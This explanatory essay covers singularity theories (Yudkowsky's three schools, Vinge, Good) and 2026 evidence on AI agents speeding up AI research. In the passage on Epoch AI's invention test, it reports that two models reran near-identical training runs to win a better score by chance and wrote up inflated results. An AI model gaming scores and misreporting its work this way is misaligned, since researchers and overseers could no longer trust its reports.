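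In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published that September, reports that the computing power going to those models in the affected kind of training fell by 59 percent the week after the restriction, but extra work on other models made up about 85 percent of the drop. This suggests that restrictions on one model can redirect research without reducing it much, though one company moving work between its own projects isn't evidence of whether governments could enforce a ban.

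Two outcomes would count against the takeover argument. Machines might stop improving before they gain some ability needed for inventing, however much hardware engineers gave them. Or they might surpass people while progress continued at about its old pace, because experiments, factories and clinical trials would take as long as ever. In the second case, machines could still meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but most of the reason for expecting a break would be gone.

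### Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, which are summarized on LessWrong, the forum he later founded. The accelerating change school, represented by Kurzweil, holds that information technology grows exponentially, so people can extend the curves to predict what engineers will be able to build. The event horizon school, represented by Vinge, holds that predicting an agent requires being at least as smart as it is, so nobody can predict what will happen after smarter-than-human minds arrive. The intelligence explosion school, represented by Good, holds that a mind able to improve itself would get better at making further improvements.

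Mild forms of these ideas are compatible, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions contradict one another. Accelerating change and the event horizon, for example, conflict over how much we can know about the future. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 and describes the world that follows. If Vinge's strong claim is right, Kurzweil's date might be defensible, but his description is guesswork.

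Accelerating change also conflicts with the intelligence explosion over whether the past trend will continue. Human inventors produced that trend with brains that hardly changed. If better inventors replace them, there is little reason to expect the trend to continue at the same rate. Anyone who expects an explosion should therefore expect the smooth curves to fail at about the time it starts. Those who still trust the curves have to explain why much better inventors would not change them.

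The conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion is less obvious. Anyone who says that a greater-than-human mind will design a still better one is predicting what it will do, which is impossible if the strict event horizon claim is true. Weakening the claim about prediction resolves the conflict. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, people might foresee that smarter machines would improve themselves without foreseeing how, or what else they would do.

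In his 1993 paper, Vinge draws on all three schools. He uses the hardware trend to estimate when a machine smarter than humans will arrive, Good's feedback argument to explain how quickly change will follow, and the limits of human understanding to argue that this change will be a break in history. These arguments are consistent as long as the hardware trend has to hold only until the machine arrives.

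Toffler and von Neumann don't fit any of the schools, because the breaks they feared could come without any machine that thinks.

### Machines doing AI research in 2026

Vinge's mechanism requires machines to help design their successors, and in 2026 AI companies began to publish measurements of this. In November, OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) described how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were speeding up the company's research. It estimated that in October agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Better agents may not account for all of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated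 and may have become better at choosing suitable ones.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI explained in its September report that this difference matters because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck as agents take over the easier ones.

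If agents did half of all research work instantly, and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90 percent of the work. OpenAI also named computing power as a constraint. In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave weak demand for hardware as one sign that the singularity was failing to happen, but OpenAI wants more computing power than it has.

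Inventing new methods is one of the harder tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent method developed by people, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

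Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training also fell short of it, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as was having one.

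This is a test of one invention, and Owen and Bye think recent models would score far better than those of a year earlier. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar results in two other cases. In each, agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper and did all the engineering without help, but the paper's original authors rejected the result.

AI could still have a large effect on the pace of research, since people can supply the ideas while agents do the engineering. The strongest outside evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively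 attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Progress can speed up without being self-reinforcing. If each generation of AI doubled the pace of research, the pace would grow without limit. If the first generation doubled it and each later one added half as much as the one before, the pace would level off below three times the original. Both series begin with a doubling, so METR's single measurement is compatible with either. Telling them apart would take several measurements, made in the same way, over successive generations of models.

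Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, warns against filling the gap with an extrapolated curve. Popular forecasts extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete on benchmarks. For September 2026, one such extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate, while the figure from OpenAI's own work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. The choice of success rate matters greatly, since OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. But Naam found that the difference between the extrapolated figures and those from OpenAI's work was growing, which is a problem for the accelerating change school in particular. Good's argument could still hold, because it doesn't depend on any benchmark trend.

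The evidence closest to Good's loop comes from OpenAI's interviews with its own staff, as reported by The Rundown AI. The staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about how to train the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.
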